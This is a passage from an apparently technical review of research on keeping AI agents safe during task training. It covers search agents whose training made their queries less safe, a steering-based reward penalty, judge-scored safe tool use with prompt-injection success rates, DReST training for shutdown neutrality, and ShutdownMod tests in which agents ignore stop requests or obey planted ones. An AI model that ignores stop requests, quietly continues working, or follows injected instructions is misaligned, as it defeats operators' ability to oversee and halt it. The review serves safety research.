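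On ordinary harmful requests, the refusal scores of the trained Qwen and Llama models stayed within one point of those of the starting models, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of the decline in safety. When the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the trained models' query safety was up to 69.6% lower than that of the starting models, and they often went on to make several harmful searches in a row. Even without being made to search first, the trained Llama model issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

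Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to competing objectives. The search reward favours queries that closely match the question, while earlier safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a safe query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose as query safety fell. Either gradient conflict or generic drift could produce these trends, and the study did not measure the gradients.

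Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal states at the start of harmful and safe searches, and took the average difference as a "harmful search" direction. Steering the original Qwen model towards the safe end of this direction raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5 out of 100. By the end of training, the models' states lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as before training.

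In Qwen, this direction was almost perpendicular to the one that controls refusals, and steering along the refusal direction barely changed the queries. A safety gradient calculated from written refusals might therefore leave search behaviour unprotected. This is only an inference, because directions in a model's internal states do not translate directly into directions in its parameters.

To restore safety, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the reward:

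r = r_task − λ·max(0, ⟨h, d⟩)

Here h is the internal state of a frozen copy of the starting model when the search begins, and d is the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1. The candidate values for λ were 8, 16 and 32. Only about one in ten queries in the harmless training data received a penalty, with an average projection of about 0.04. At λ = 16, a projection of that size subtracts 0.64 from the reward, which is a lot if a correct answer earns 1.

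The penalty restored query safety to the level of the starting models within 200 steps. It had little effect on accuracy and required 0.3% more computation. This shows that tuning the weight of a penalty can be enough, without gradient surgery, when the penalty targets the right behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not try gradient projection, so we can't tell from this result whether it works better than the penalty.

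The researchers' control for the choice of direction is weak. Penalising a random direction did not help, but every training query had a negative projection on that direction, so the penalty was always zero. Reversing the direction would have penalised every query. A fairer control would use an unrelated direction and penalise as many queries, by as much, as the remedy does. The main experiments also used one seed per configuration, and the researchers tested the remedy with the same trigger that had revealed the problem.

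### Rewarding safe tool use

A developer can also reward safe conduct over a whole series of actions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with GRPO on harmful and harmless tool-use tasks, including some that an agent could complete either safely or unsafely. At each step, the model plans, may write out a safety check, and then uses a tool, answers or refuses.

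For each task, a language-model judge compares four attempts in pairs and picks the safer, more appropriate one in each pair. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, up to 3 points. The reward also includes up to 2 points for correct format and a deduction for long turns. Task success has no separate term, so it counts only when the judge considers it, and the judge's preferences implicitly set its weight relative to safety.

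Two agents might both end by refusing, one immediately and the other after following a malicious instruction and opening a sensitive page. A score based on the final outcome could be the same for both, but the judge compares whole attempts, so it can rank the immediate refusal higher.

The table compares the models before and after training. The harm score measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks, and the last column shows how often malicious instructions inserted into the user's prompt succeed.

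| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Phi-4 became less safe on all three safety measures, but before training it had refused 43% of harmless tasks. After training, the three models had nearly the same harm scores and refusal rates on harmful tasks. The reward seems to have moved them from different starting points towards a similar balance of usefulness and safety, as a fixed weighting of the two might.

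Part of the improvement may come from the plan-and-check format. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 when it used this format without training. A comparison of the trained models with their originals cannot show whether separate task and safety rewards or a corrected gradient would have reached a better balance.

### Stop requests

Stop requests can put the goals themselves in conflict. If an agent earns reward only for finished work, obeying a request to stop costs it reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, try to remove this incentive by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. Their reward, DReST, is

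reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

The agent repeats the same task many times, and *i* is the number of the current attempt. There are *k* possible running times, and *a* is the number of earlier attempts with the same running time as the current one. The agent collects value *c*, and *m* is the most it could collect in that running time. The constant *λ* is 0.9 in the experiments, which use gridworlds (small simulated mazes).

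Suppose the agent can choose between two running times and has chosen the longer one in all of its first ten attempts. On the eleventh, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while choosing the shorter one multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or 1.69. The agent cannot see its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each running time half the time and then collect as much as it can. An earlier proof shows that every policy maximising this reward is fully neutral and fully useful in this sense.

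In unfamiliar gridworlds, agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. Usefulness here means how well an agent did compared with the best possible result for the running time it chose. If the best short run earns 2 and the best long run earns 4, a neutral agent that chooses each equally often earns 3 on average and an agent that always runs longer earns 4, but both count as fully useful. The measure therefore leaves out the reward a neutral agent gives up by sometimes choosing the shorter run.

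The group later used DReST to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice prompts. The test gave the models a kind of choice they had not seen in training, in which they could make a longer run more likely only by accepting a lower score for every possible running time. Training lowered the mean probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama, averaged over five seeds. For each model, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

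This is good evidence that the training generalises beyond its own format, though only to other multiple-choice questions. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every running time, so it had partly learned to avoid that option rather than follow the intended rule. A neutral agent should not give up score to avoid shutdown, but these tests do not show that it will obey an instruction to stop in the middle of a job.

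DReST achieves this by changing the reward, so there is no separate safety gradient to project. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also changes the agent's goal, and tests whether the agent accepts being shut down and having that goal changed.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measure how agents respond to stop requests during longer work. They cut off a recorded series of actions, insert a request to stop and record the agent's reply. The agent can check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two coding benchmarks and real developer sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developer sessions.

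The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2. In the last column, the request came from a file or database result that the agent read while working, so stopping was the mistake.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
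| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A safety loss that only made stopping more likely could improve the first two columns and worsen the third. Training needs examples of both genuine and planted requests, and the agent needs a way to tell them apart. But in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

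The test also has to cover different points in the task. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% early in the recording to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. Most agents that didn't comply on the benchmarks issued another task command without openly refusing to stop, so a search for written refusals would miss them.

Biyani and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show what task training changed. To find out, researchers could run the same tests on copies of a model saved before, during and after training. The tests do not cover agents that try to prevent a stop request from being sent, and they record what an agent decides without checking whether a running process ends.

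### Gradient measurements close to agent training

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured the angle between task gradients and stop-request gradients while training a language-model agent, or to have adjusted one to reduce its conflict with the other. There is also no direct evidence for other kinds of agent compliance. The joint safety and task methods reviewed in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) act on training examples, rewards and the selection of attempts.

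Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, have an agent propose repairs to its failed attempts, then apply a Pareto filter that considers security, usefulness and excessive refusal. They report 82.6% less harmful compliance than strong baselines. Unlike multiple-gradient descent, which works on gradients, the filter compares attempts, so it does not show whether the gradients conflict.

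*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) measures gradients in agent training, but for reasoning and tool use rather than task performance and safety. Across 16 attempts, the two gradients were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular gradients do not conflict, so a small step along their average improves both objectives, although the paper concludes that averaging them gives a compromise that suits neither.

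Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measured the cosine between task and safety gradients in guard models, which screen requests before they reach an agent. Every 20 steps, they used the cosine s to adjust the weight λ on a safety penalty. After smoothing, the rule amounts to

λ_new = λ·(1 − 0.025·s)

Even with exactly opposite gradients, the penalty weight λ grows by only 2.5% at each adjustment. Training on 2,000 examples for three epochs in batches of 32 takes about 188 steps, or nine adjustments, so λ could rise from 0.1 to at most 0.125. If adjustments are instead timed by the smaller batches of 8 that make up each step, the maximum is about 0.25. The method is therefore close to using a fixed weight. One guard model refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning on harmless data, none afterward, and 15 when the fine-tuning included the penalty.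 The test was small, and a guard model does not carry out tasks itself.

### Obstacles to transferring the methods

When violations are rare, GRPO gets little safety signal. Suppose an agent ignores 0.8% of stop requests, the overall rate on SWE-bench, and training uses eight independent attempts per prompt. Only about 6% of these groups of eight will contain a violation, and the rest provide no safety signal. A batch of 32 prompts would contain about two useful groups, too few for a reliable gradient. Projection and a larger weight can't make up for the missing signal, but training on chosen examples of violations could provide it.

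Delayed rewards add more noise. An agent might exceed its permissions at step 5 of 30 and receive the penalty only at the end, and GRPO applies that penalty to the whole attempt. If the gradients of the 30 steps are equal in length and nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the attempt's gradient and the gradient of the violating step is only about 0.18. The harmless steps average out over many attempts, but when violations are rare, there are few such attempts to average. Projecting against this noisy gradient could remove useful task learning and do little to prevent the violation. Judging each action separately would help both projection and weighting.

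The situations an agent faces also change as it learns. A better agent gets further into its tasks, where it may find passwords, delete files or receive a stop request when the work is almost complete. Safety examples collected from the original model may include none of these situations, and recalculating the safety gradient on outdated examples cannot make up for that.

A rise in ignored stop requests does not by itself show that gradient conflict was responsible. The agent may have become more skilled, its safety training may have drifted, or it may have learned from the training data to keep going. To test for conflict, researchers could calculate a safety gradient at regular intervals from a separate set of genuine and planted stop requests, then take its inner product with the applied parameter update. They would also need to train two matched agents on the same stop-request examples,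 one with a tuned safety weight and the other with projection, and test both on interruptions that neither had seen.
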